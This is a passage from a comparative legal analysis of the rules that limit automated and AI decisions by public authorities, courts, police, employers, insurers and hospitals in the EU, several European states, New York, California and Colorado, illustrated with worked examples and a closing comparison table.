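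The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt objected that the five conditions do not determine whether a decision is based solely on profiling. Members of parliament put her criticism to the government, which answered in July 2025 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*, 2025). The government found the mismatch understandable because the conditions apply to selection that falls outside the ban. It accepted the advice and saw no conflict with *SCHUFA*. It also said the CJEU had not ruled on national laws that create exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's list of what such laws must contain. Parliament had asked for a list of all possibly unlawful government algorithms. The government declined to make one because tools that met the conditions did not fall under the ban, and preferred to work on its existing public register of algorithms.

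The government assumed that the tools met the conditions. It told parliament that, as far as it knew, a selection affected people only after meaningful human involvement. The tax administration had already given the authority less reassuring information in April. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter sent in August, the tax administration was using more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented justification, and there seemed to be no regular checks for discrimination. Some tools involved no human intervention, or the administration did not know whether they did. The authority acknowledged that this is not always unlawful, because a selection without significant consequences needs no human involvement. It gave the tax administration until 1 December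 2025 to produce a plan for testing every tool, and told it to examine whether automated risk selection needs a specific law after all.

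## When may a public authority or a court decide by machine?

A private company may generally choose how it reaches its decisions, so a bank that satisfies Article 22 can let software decide on loans. Public authorities have only the powers that the law gives them, so public law sets its own limits on automation. These limits also protect companies, whose data the GDPR mostly doesn't cover, and they apply to simple programs as well as complex ones.

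### Fixed rules and discretion

An official who receives a power must exercise it herself, or through staff whom the law allows to act for her. If the power lets her choose between several lawful outcomes, which lawyers call discretion, she must make that choice in each case and may not replace it with a rule that allows no exceptions.

In *British Oxygen* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an authority with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The Board of Trade could give grants for industrial equipment, but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The court let the refusal stand because the Board had listened to the company. If a program had applied the £25 limit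 with no official involved, the company would have had no one to ask for an exception.

Suppose a law imposes a fine of €25 for each month or part of a month that a form is late, and lets the authority waive the fine if paying it would cause undue hardship. Marta's form was due on 30 April and arrives on 3 August. It is three full months and part of a fourth late, so she owes €100. The law gives the authority no choice about the amount, and software will calculate it at least as reliably as a clerk.

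Marta then asks for the fine to be waived because she spent the spring in hospital and lives on sick pay. No formula defines undue hardship. A program could waive the fine for everyone with a monthly income below €1,200, but that would exclude Marta, who receives €1,250 and pays €200 a month for treatment. An official can take the treatment into account even if nobody thought of it when designing the form.

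Language models have weakened part of this argument, since a model could read Marta's letter and weigh the cost of her treatment. But the legislature gave the choice to an authority whose officials answer for it. Only the legislature can change who holds that power, however good the models become, and some legislatures have begun to do so.

### Germany's discretion test

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions by an authority in an individual case. An authority may issue such an act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the act involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, using the Justice Ministry's text). A margin of assessment is the freedom to judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts, as when examiners grade an essay. The section took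 effect on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling), and most German states have since copied it, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024).

A law or regulation must permit automation for that kind of decision. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets broadcasters automate notices about the broadcasting fee, again only where there is no discretion. An authority could automate Marta's fine if a regulation allowed it. It could not automate her waiver, even to grant it, because section 35a makes no exception for decisions in a person's favour.

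An authority that fully automates a decision must still consider unusual facts. Baden-Württemberg's bill to copy section 35a also required authorities to consider relevant facts that a person reports, if the automated procedure would otherwise miss them. An authority therefore needs a place for people to write such facts and a way to get them to an official.

Tax and social security law use a looser test. As Guckelberger explains, they allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and the authority decides whether to automate. A taxpayer can create such a reason by filling in a free-text field on her return. Legislators have also removed discretion to make automation possible. The 2016 act that introduced section 35a made the surcharge for late annual tax returns compulsory in most cases where the return has not been filed within fourteen months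 of the end of the tax year.

Section 35a does not cover a decision that an official signs. If she signs whatever the software proposes, the authority has formally complied with the section, and the person affected has to rely on Article 22, where the test is whether the official had real influence on the decision.

### Germany and Austria loosen their rules

The federal and state governments want to reverse the German rule, so that authorities may automate decisions unless a law forbids it. They agreed on this change in December 2025 in the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (Bund und Länder, 2025), and it is due by the end of 2027.

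The Interior Ministry has since drafted a bill. According to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, each authority would decide for itself whether to automate, without needing a specific legal basis. Authorities could automate discretionary decisions, with exceptions that include complex balancing decisions, cases that weigh heavily on fundamental rights, and applicants who give comprehensible reasons for wanting a closer look. They would need controls such as risk management, but the draft does not specify how to design them. The cabinet did not adopt the bill at its meeting on 2 December 2026. According to *Bürokratieabbau*, a report on the finance site aktiencheck, it was expected to do so the following week.

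The draft may be hard to reconcile with Article 22. A general clause would have to provide the safeguards that *SCHUFA* requires, including human intervention, for every authority at once. A right to have an official consider the case only if the person gives good reasons is also narrower than a right for anyone who asks.

Bavaria has already allowed AI to make discretionary decisions, in principle in all administrative procedures, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. State minister Florian Herrmann named grants, public contracts, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses. The opposition Greens called the law a blank cheque for AI.

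Austria started from a stricter rule, under which a person had to approve every administrative decision (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to let authorities issue written decisions entirely by fixed rules or by AI. The change then needed only the upper house's approval, which observers considered a formality, and publication.

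The Austrian government intends to use the new power for mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, and a regulation will list them. State secretary Alexander Pröll assured parliament that the power was not meant for individual building permits. But the law also covers decisions involving discretion, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, so the limit to mass decisions depends largely on what the government puts in the regulation.

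According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a report from the parliament's press service, the authority must test the system beforehand, check continuously that its decisions are lawful, label them as automated, and be able to intervene at any time. The recipient can object within two weeks, with or without giving reasons. An objection makes the decision lapse retroactively, and the authority has to decide again.

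If a person makes the new decision, this is a strong form of human review on request, because the contested decision has no effect in the meantime. An objection would cancel Marta's fine until the authority had reconsidered it. But she might still be in hospital when the two weeks for objecting run out.

### France's limit on self-revising algorithms

France allows some of what section 35a forbids. In 2018 parliament used the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law to relax the 1978 ban, letting public authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators challenged the bill, arguing that it would transfer the administration's power to assess individual cases to programs that set their own rules.

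The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the ruling of France's constitutional court on the bill, upheld the provision. The judges reasoned that the software would assess each person only by rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance, and that the authority could not apply any rules other than the law in force. They also relied on three conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request. If secrecy rules prevent it from explaining how the algorithm works, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
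- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal. Courts can also review the decision and demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health.

The law also requires the authority to keep control of the algorithm and its changes. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) added the purpose of this control, which is to let the authority explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed her case. The judges concluded from this requirement that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation. This rules out a model that updates itself after every case. An authority may be able to use a machine-learning model that it has trained, tested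 and then frozen, but only if it can explain individual results.

Under these conditions, an authority could use software to fine Marta. It might also automate some waiver decisions using published income limits, although French courts generally expect an authority with discretion to examine each case individually. It could not automate the decision on Marta's waiver request, because the request is based on her illness and the software would have to process health data.

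The duty to inform people covers more decisions than the ban does. It applies whenever an algorithm makes an individual administrative decision or helps an official make one, even if the algorithm uses no personal data, according to a report published by Vie publique, the French government's information site.

### Italy and New York

Italian courts developed their rules in disputes over teachers. The education ministry used an algorithm to match thousands of teachers with vacant posts, and some complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In 2018 the regional administrative court in Rome rejected the method on principle. In the passage that Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote, the court objected to a "wholly impersonal" mechanism that could not evaluate individual cases. It thought that an authority using one abdicated its function.

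The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed in two judgments of 2019. In judgment 2270, in April, it welcomed software for standardised procedures that involve many applications, rely on data that are certain and leave no discretion. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people write and the machine applies. The authority must therefore make its choices beforehand and provide a reasonable solution even for improbable cases, and courts must be able to review the rule in full.

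In Judgment 8472, in December, the judges went further and found no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions from automation. They set three requirements, which Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, calls transparency, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination. Non-exclusivity means that the process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated decision. The judges took this from Article 22 and treated it as a general principle. They did not make clear whether someone must look at every result or only be able to correct one when a teacher complains. The teachers won both cases because nobody could explain how the algorithm had assigned the posts, not because the human contribution was missing.

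The Council of State has since distinguished such decisions from those left strictly to people with software as support, in a 2025 ruling that Benelli (2025) quotes. It regards the latter as traditional administration with a computer as an aid. As with credit scores, much then depends on whether the official really weighs the output.

Italy's legislature has set a stricter rule for AI. Article 14 of Law 132, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), allows authorities to use AI only to support their decisions. Its use must respect the decision-making power of the person, who remains "solely responsible" for the outcome. The law adopts the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so a program that applies a fixed ranking may fall outside it and remain subject only to the 2019 judgments. On that reading, an authority could still automate Marta's fine, provided a person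 can correct it, but a language model could only advise on her waiver. Article 14 also requires authorities to comply with their existing staff and budget. An official who must approve 300 proposals a day is responsible for all of them, even if she doesn't have time to read them.

New York regulates automated decisions according to what is at stake, whether or not they involve discretion. Section 402 of its State Technology Law, in *Use of automated decision-making systems by agencies* (enacted 2024, effective 21 December 2025), covers public assistance benefits, functions with a material impact on a person's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, and anything that affects a statutory or constitutional right. In these areas, state agencies and others acting for them may not use or buy an automated decision-making system unless it is subject to "continued and operational meaningful human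 review".

Under this wording, a benefit calculation needs human review even if the statute leaves the agency no discretion, a case in which Germany's test would permit full automation. The review applies to the system, so the section doesn't clearly require a person to examine each decision, although "operational" suggests more than an annual audit. The section also forbids automation that causes state employees to lose their jobs or hours, or that transfers their existing duties to the software.

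### Decisions reserved to judges

Legislators have been stricter with courts. France still keeps automated profiles out of rulings on a person's behaviour, as it has since 1978.

When Italian courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132 requires the magistrate (a term that in Italy includes prosecutors) to make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The Justice Ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and ancillary administrative tasks. An Italian judge could apparently read an AI system's assessment of a witness and accept it after thinking about it, but a French judge could not if the assessment profiled the witness's personality and the ruling judged the witness's behaviour.

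Article 15 does not specify what happens to a judgment if the judge signs an AI draft without reading it, and it is unclear whether "simplifying judicial work" includes drafting the reasons. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the new rules, particularly in criminal trials.

Courts automate some steps that involve no judgement. German law expressly allows courts to process payment orders by machine. A court issues these orders at a creditor's request without examining whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects in time, the creditor has to pursue the claim in ordinary proceedings before a judge. Otherwise the creditor can obtain an enforceable order although no judge has considered the claim, so the debtor's protection depends on her opening the letter and responding.

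### Police decisions and passenger data

Article 22 does not apply when the police or prosecutors use personal data to prevent or prosecute crime. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, and each member state has to write it into its own law. Member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless EU or national law authorises them. The authorising law must contain safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive has no exception for consent or contracts.

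These decisions may be based on sensitive data only with suitable safeguards, and the directive bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of that data. The United Kingdom has its own rules for the police and the intelligence services.

Article 11 alone would let a legislature authorise an automated police decision and offer human review afterwards. A separate EU directive of 2016, on air passengers, requires the review first. Airlines send booking data to a national unit, which automatically compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. An officer must then review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on for action. As with the Dutch tax flags, a person considers the automated result before it has consequences.

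A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, partly because of the error rate. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people identified by the automated comparison were wrong matches.

The Court therefore required member states to give officers clear rules and objective criteria for the review. Officers must check whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing was non-discriminatory. The authorities must prefer the result of the individual review to the automated result. The traveller must also be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court.

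The judges also held that the directive's term "pre-determined criteria" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. This is stricter than the limit set by the French judges, who excluded self-revising algorithms only as the sole basis of a decision. The CJEU excluded them even though an officer checks every match, reasoning that officers cannot review a match properly if they cannot find out why the program produced it. The ruling interprets the passenger data directive, so it doesn't automatically apply to police software in general, but the same difficulty arises wherever an officer has to check a result that nobody can explain.

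### The cost of deciding by hand

Governments that loosen these rules argue that human decisions are too slow for mass administration. Austria's economic chamber, WKÖ, supported the new Austrian law, arguing that companies spend €21.1 billion a year on bureaucratic tasks. Germany's Interior Ministry expects its draft to save the administration €226 million a year at first, and up to €460 million in the long term. The Austrian figure covers all bureaucratic work, and the German estimate includes other reforms, such as treating a permit as granted when the authority has not answered within three months, so neither measures the cost of requiring a person to decide.

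The reply is that many mass decisions leave officials no discretion. A German authority can already use software to issue 100,000 fines like Marta's if a legal provision allows it, which leaves its officials more time for the waivers. In 2019 the Council of State welcomed automation for this kind of work.

The objection is stronger for discretionary decisions made in large numbers, such as thousands of similar grant applications under a law that permits but doesn't require payment. If officials follow the same internal guideline every time, their involvement may add little except delay. Herrmann also pointed out that courts overturn human decisions.

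A legislature can solve this by turning the guideline into a binding rule, as Germany did with its surcharge for late tax returns. Elected politicians then choose the criteria, and applicants know them in advance. But the rule disadvantages people whose circumstances nobody foresaw, so it needs an exception like Marta's waiver, decided by an official.

Letting AI exercise the discretion itself avoids rewriting the law, but it may shift work to the courts. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat in the Bavarian parliament, predicted that it would lead to a great many lawsuits. It is too early to tell whether he is right. The Italian education ministry used a much simpler algorithm and still lost in court because it could not explain the results.

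## How are the newer bans in work, health care and consumer services worded?

Article 22 covers all kinds of significant decisions, but companies can often rely on one of its exceptions. Since 2024, legislators in the EU and the United States have also written rules for particular decisions, such as closing a courier's account, dismissing an employee or refusing to pay for an operation. None of these newer bans has an exception for contracts or consent. They also differ in how they define what software may not do, so the same procedure can be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another.

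### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It also covers cleaning, care work and translation, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains. Platforms usually treat their workers as self-employed, but the directive's rules on automated management protect them whether they are employees or self-employed.

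Under Article 10(5) of the European Union's official text, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule therefore covers temporary measures. Uber's software has temporarily closed accounts after a first fraud flag, a decision that Article 10(5) requires a person to make. The article has no exception for urgent cases. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has threatened her, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend him. A company of Uber's size can arrange that, but a small delivery service may struggle.

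The weak point of Article 10(5) is the word "taken", because the article does not require the person who closes an account to have any particular training or to open the worker's file. Article 10(2) does require competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, and it protects staff from dismissal for doing this job. But it applies to staff who oversee the systems and evaluate their effects, an evaluation the platform must carry out at least every two years. A court could well extend these requirements to the person who closes accounts, since expecting less of that person would be odd. Even if no court does, a platform whose employee confirms every closure without reading it still has to satisfy Article 22.

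Article 11 makes it riskier for a platform to confirm account closures without reading them. The platform must give the worker written reasons for closing her account no later than the day the closure takes effect. She can discuss them with a contact person who has the competence and authority for the task. She can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rights apply to any decision that an automated system "took or supported", so she doesn't have to prove that the software was decisive, which people who sue over credit scores in Germany often have to do.

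The deadline for correcting an account closure can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If the closure infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of deciding on it. A driver who asks for a review on day 10 may not get a reply until day 24, ten days after that deadline. The directive doesn't require the platform to reopen the account while he waits. Article 11 also excludes workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, so some self-employed people may have a right to a human decision but not to the reasons or the review.

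Software may still set the price of each job and choose who gets it. It may apparently also refuse to pay for a job, because the directive requires written reasons for such a refusal but mentions a human decision-maker only where a decision concerns an account or contract or causes equivalent harm. Workers can ask for an explanation in all these cases. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated management and can impose fines up to the same maximum as for the most serious breaches of the GDPR.

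### Most member states missed the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), citing the news site EUobserver. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted three, not including Lithuania. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

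The delay matters because a worker generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has implemented it. A courier in Tallinn can already insist that a person decide whether to close her account. If an app closes a Berlin courier's account, she still depends on Article 22, so the platform can try to show that the automated closure was necessary for the contract.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take late governments to the CJEU, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a whistle-blower directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive,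 since employers' groups have already asked for changes. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute considered the delay less serious, especially in countries with recent or upcoming elections, but warned that the Czech government might use the new law to reduce protection for other workers.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", passed the legislature in September 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to deactivate her account. If an employer relied "primarily" on the system's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine it, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Employers would also have had to tell workers and job applicants about such systems in advance, and could not have based decisions solely or primarily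 on customer ratings.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He shared its author's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as the National Law Review quotes him. HR Dive adds that he thought the bill could deprive employers of a way to reward good workers, and that he expected new privacy regulations to deal with part of the problem. Choi (2025), a Republican opponent, had complained in *SB 7 Veto Request* that the bill would apply to spreadsheets and covered independent contractors. None of Newsom's quoted objections concerned the ban on sole reliance itself.

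Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which became much milder as it moved through the legislature. The spring version, in the California Legislature's analysis, required a human reviewer to investigate independently whenever an employer used an automated system's output "to assist" in a dismissal. A later version required the investigation only if the employer "primarily" relied on the output. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the last amendments replaced the investigation with a duty to "corroborate" and removed independent contractors and account deactivations from the bill. As a result, the law doesn't protect ride-hailing drivers who work as contractors. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

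The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers computations based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produce a score, classification or recommendation and materially affect people. It has two levels:

- An employer may not rely solely on such a system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee.
- If the employer "primarily relies" on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. She may use the data behind the output *or* other information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews with witnesses.

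If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The ban doesn't cover hiring, pay, promotion or scheduling. The spring version would not have allowed customer ratings as the main input to such decisions, but they may now count as corroboration.

The statute doesn't define "primarily relies". Suppose a manager dismisses someone after reading a software score and two supervisors' evaluations. The score may not have been the primary basis if it carried less weight than the two evaluations together. But it was still decisive if the evaluations were lukewarm and the manager would have kept the employee without it. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a law firm's comment on SB 7, had already noted that the line between "solely" and "primarily" was unclear.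 SB 947 leaves the same question open, and the National Law Review expects it to be litigated.

Employers have a reason to deny that they relied primarily on a system, because primary reliance triggers the corroboration requirement, a written notice to the employee and her right to a description of the data the system used about her. SB 947 partly offsets this. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A careful employer will therefore corroborate every software-assisted dismissal and keep a record. The clause mistakenly refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the drafters had removed deactivation elsewhere. Courts will probably read the phrase to include dismissals.

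California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. An earlier version let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that clause. According to the National Law Review, employees may still try to bring claims under a California statute that lets them enforce the labor code on the state's behalf. A union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement if the agreement contains its own protection against algorithmic management. California's separate privacy regulations still apply to the larger employers they cover.

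### A worker flagged for protected leave

Dana works in a California warehouse and takes four weeks of family leave. State law bars her employer from dismissing her for taking it. Her approved leave is recorded in the personnel system, but the attendance software uses only time-clock data. It counts 20 missed shifts, gives her a reliability score of 31 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her.

If the system sends the dismissal letter itself, the employer has relied solely on the software and broken SB 947.

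Suppose a manager, Luis, receives the recommendation, opens the time-clock records, finds the same 20 missed shifts the software reported, and signs. SB 947 expressly allows him to corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output. One could object that he has corroborated nothing, because checking the records can't uncover an error caused by what they leave out. A court might agree, but the wording favours the employer. The rule against using misleading output doesn't help Dana here, because it applies only when corroboration fails or the reviewer concludes that the output is misleading, and Luis has noticed nothing wrong.

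The dismissal is still unlawful, because another clause of SB 947 forbids employers to use a system in a way that violates employment law, and the leave law also protects Dana. Neither protection depends on how carefully anyone checked the score. She has a strong case, but the human check did not prevent her dismissal.

If Luis had opened her personnel file, he would have seen the approved leave and concluded that the score was misleading. The employer could then have dismissed her only for reasons that didn't rest on the score. The word "or" in the final text lets him skip the file. The earlier versions required an independent investigation, which would probably have led him to the file.

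Whether Dana discovers the mistake depends on what she is told. If the employer accepts that it primarily relied on the software, it must send her a separate notice with the name of someone to contact and, on request, describe the data it used. She would recognise the four weeks there at once. If the employer decides that it did not primarily rely on the software, it sends no notice. The burden of proof shifts only after someone has shown that the employer used a system, and Dana may not know that one exists.

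### Medical refusals by insurers

Many American health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Since 2025, California has restricted the use of software in this review. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, pointed out that insurers nationwide denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of those denials, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). These figures include denials of every kind, and some customers who didn't appeal presumably had weak cases. But a right to human review on request does little for patients if so few ask for it.

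Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" health care based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity, so a person must act before care is refused on those grounds.

This is also a human-decision rule, but it is stricter than the Platform Work Directive's because it requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. When the insurer refuses treatment, it must give the patient the clinical reasons, and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A reviewer who signs without reading the case breaks the law even though she made the decision.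 But the statute sets no minimum time per case, so insurers can still leave reviewers little time to read.

Under the ban, software may still refuse a claim because the patient's plan excludes the treatment, since that isn't a question of medical necessity. It can probably also approve treatment, because the ban lists only actions unfavourable to the patient and the law elsewhere lets ordinary staff approve requests. But the sentence that reserves determinations of medical necessity for professionals isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, so automated approval carries some legal risk.

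The word "delay" causes a different difficulty. Suppose software approves simple requests at once and sends doubtful ones to a physician, who takes four days. Patients with doubtful requests wait longer because of the software's assessment. A literal reading would forbid this sorting. That result seems unlikely, since the law allows up to five business days for most decisions and 72 hours for urgent ones. Insurers that exceed these periods, or break any other requirement, face administrative penalties.

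### Clinical judgement in hospitals

California's AB 1979, which Newsom also signed on 30 September 2026, applies to the clinics and hospitals that provide the care. The California Nurses Association sponsored it. The April version required them to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the output of a clinical decision support system, and that a licensed professional *exercised* independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, May 2026 edition). By July, the Medical Board was describing a duty to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional *retains the ability* to exercise that judgement.

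GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted, which has the softer wording. If a hospital program recommended sending a patient home and a doctor agreed without examining him, the hospital would have breached the April text by failing to ensure that she used her judgement. Under the final text, it complies if she could reasonably have disagreed. It might still be in breach if it expected her to clear 40 such recommendations an hour, since a professional without time to think has arguably lost the ability to judge.

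The firmer part of the act forbids these providers to use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. A program may not diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray and start treatment on its own, but it may draft the diagnosis for a radiologist, who can adopt it unchanged. The act exempts reminders, record-keeping and similar tasks that need no professional judgement.

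Medical boards handle violations by physicians. Licensing boards can also go to court to stop a violation that amounts to practising without a licence. This covers the independent program but probably not the overloaded doctor. The act provides no specific remedy against a hospital whose only fault is leaving its staff too little time, although other laws may provide one.

### Colorado's review after the decision

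In May 2026, Colorado chose to regulate automated decisions rather than ban them, through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. From 1 January 2027, a lender there that lets software refuse Anna's loan must publicly announce that it uses such technology and, within 30 days of refusing her, explain in plain language what part the technology played. She can then ask the lender to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider. The right to correct doesn't extend to predictions or scores, so she can dispute the missed payment on her record but not the score that the software computed from it.

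The law applies when technology is used to "materially influence" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the person. This covers far more than rules limited to decisions based "solely" on automation, because it includes ordinary decision support in which a person really decides.

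Under the definition of "meaningful human review", the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, know the principal factors behind the output, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and "not default to the system output". If Dana worked in Colorado, a reviewer who met this standard would almost certainly find her approved leave. The reviewer would be more likely to catch the error than Luis, who could stop at the time-clock records. But Dana would have to ask for the review, and she would already have lost her job.

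She would receive it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act doesn't define that phrase, and a lender that refuses thousands of applicants a day could argue that a person can't look at every complaint. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to issue rules on these rights, which could limit that argument.

Many decisions fall outside the law. It exempts health care organisations covered by federal privacy law for most purposes, treats many insurers as already compliant, and excludes various fraud prevention activities. An Uber driver whose account the company closed over a fraud flag would have trouble using the law, both because of the fraud exclusions and because the employment category requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship.

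Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before he sues, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Which decisions each trigger word catches

Suppose a company dismissed 1,000 people last year:

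- In 50 cases, software sent the letter and nobody looked.
- In 300, a manager compared the software's recommendation with the software's own data and followed it.
- In 400, a manager weighed a software score together with evaluations and interviews, and the score affected the result.
- In 250, nobody used software.

If each phrase applied to these dismissals, "solely" in SB 947 would cover 50 of the 1,000. The same word in Article 22 could cover up to 350, depending on how many of the managers had real influence. "Taken by a human being" would cover 50 if read literally, and as many as Article 22 if courts require the person to have real influence. "Primarily relies" would probably cover 350. "Materially influence" would cover 750, as "to assist" would have done in the spring version of SB 947.

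Colorado's law has the widest trigger but the weakest protection. The company could lawfully make all 1,000 dismissals there, and would have to give 750 people an explanation and, on request, perhaps a review. California's ban on sole reliance would make 50 dismissals unlawful outright and require corroboration for the other 300 that relied primarily on software. Cost is part of the reason, since few legislatures would make employers investigate every decision in which a score played some part. The spring version of McNerney's bill combined a wide trigger with a demanding check, but the Assembly's committees and the final amendments both changed it.

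The public-sector rules use other dividing lines, such as whether an official has discretion. The table sets them beside the rest.

| Law | Trigger | Decisions covered | What a person must do, and when | Who enforces it | What it lets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "Based solely" on automated processing | Significant decisions of all kinds | Have real influence before the decision takes effect; under an exception, reconsider on request | Data protection authorities, courts | Scores that a person really weighs |
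| EU Platform Work Directive | "Taken by a human being" | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | Decide beforehand; answer a request for review within two weeks | Data protection authorities, once national law is in place | Automated pricing and allocation of jobs; on a literal reading, unread confirmations |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | "Solely"; "primarily relies" | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the decision before the employer uses the output | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | Corroboration from the same data; automated hiring and pay |
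| California SB 1120 | "Deny, delay, or modify" | Insurers' decisions on medical necessity | As a licensed professional, decide on the patient's own record before any refusal | State regulators of health plans and insurers | Refusals on other grounds; probably automated approvals |
| California AB 1979 | "Independently perform" | Clinical functions that require a licence | Perform the function, with the ability to judge independently | Professional licensing boards | AI advice that a clinician adopts unchanged |
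| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | "Materially influence" | Decisions on jobs, credit, housing, insurance and similar matters | Review an adverse decision afterwards, on request, where commercially reasonable | Attorney general | Full automation |
| EU police directive, Article 11 | "Solely" | Police decisions that harm or significantly affect a person | Intervene as the authorising law provides | National supervisory authorities, courts | Automation that a law authorises |
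| Germany, section 35a | Discretion or a margin of assessment | Binding decisions by authorities | Use the discretion before the authority issues the decision | Administrative courts | Automation of fixed rules where a legal provision permits it; proposals that an official signs |
| France, 2018 reform | "Solely" on an algorithm | Individual administrative decisions | Decide any appeal without relying solely on the algorithm | Administrative courts | Explainable automated decisions that use no sensitive data |
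| Italy, Law 132, Article 14 | AI may only support the decision | Decisions by public authorities | Take the decision and answer for it | Administrative courts | Proposals that an official has no time to read |
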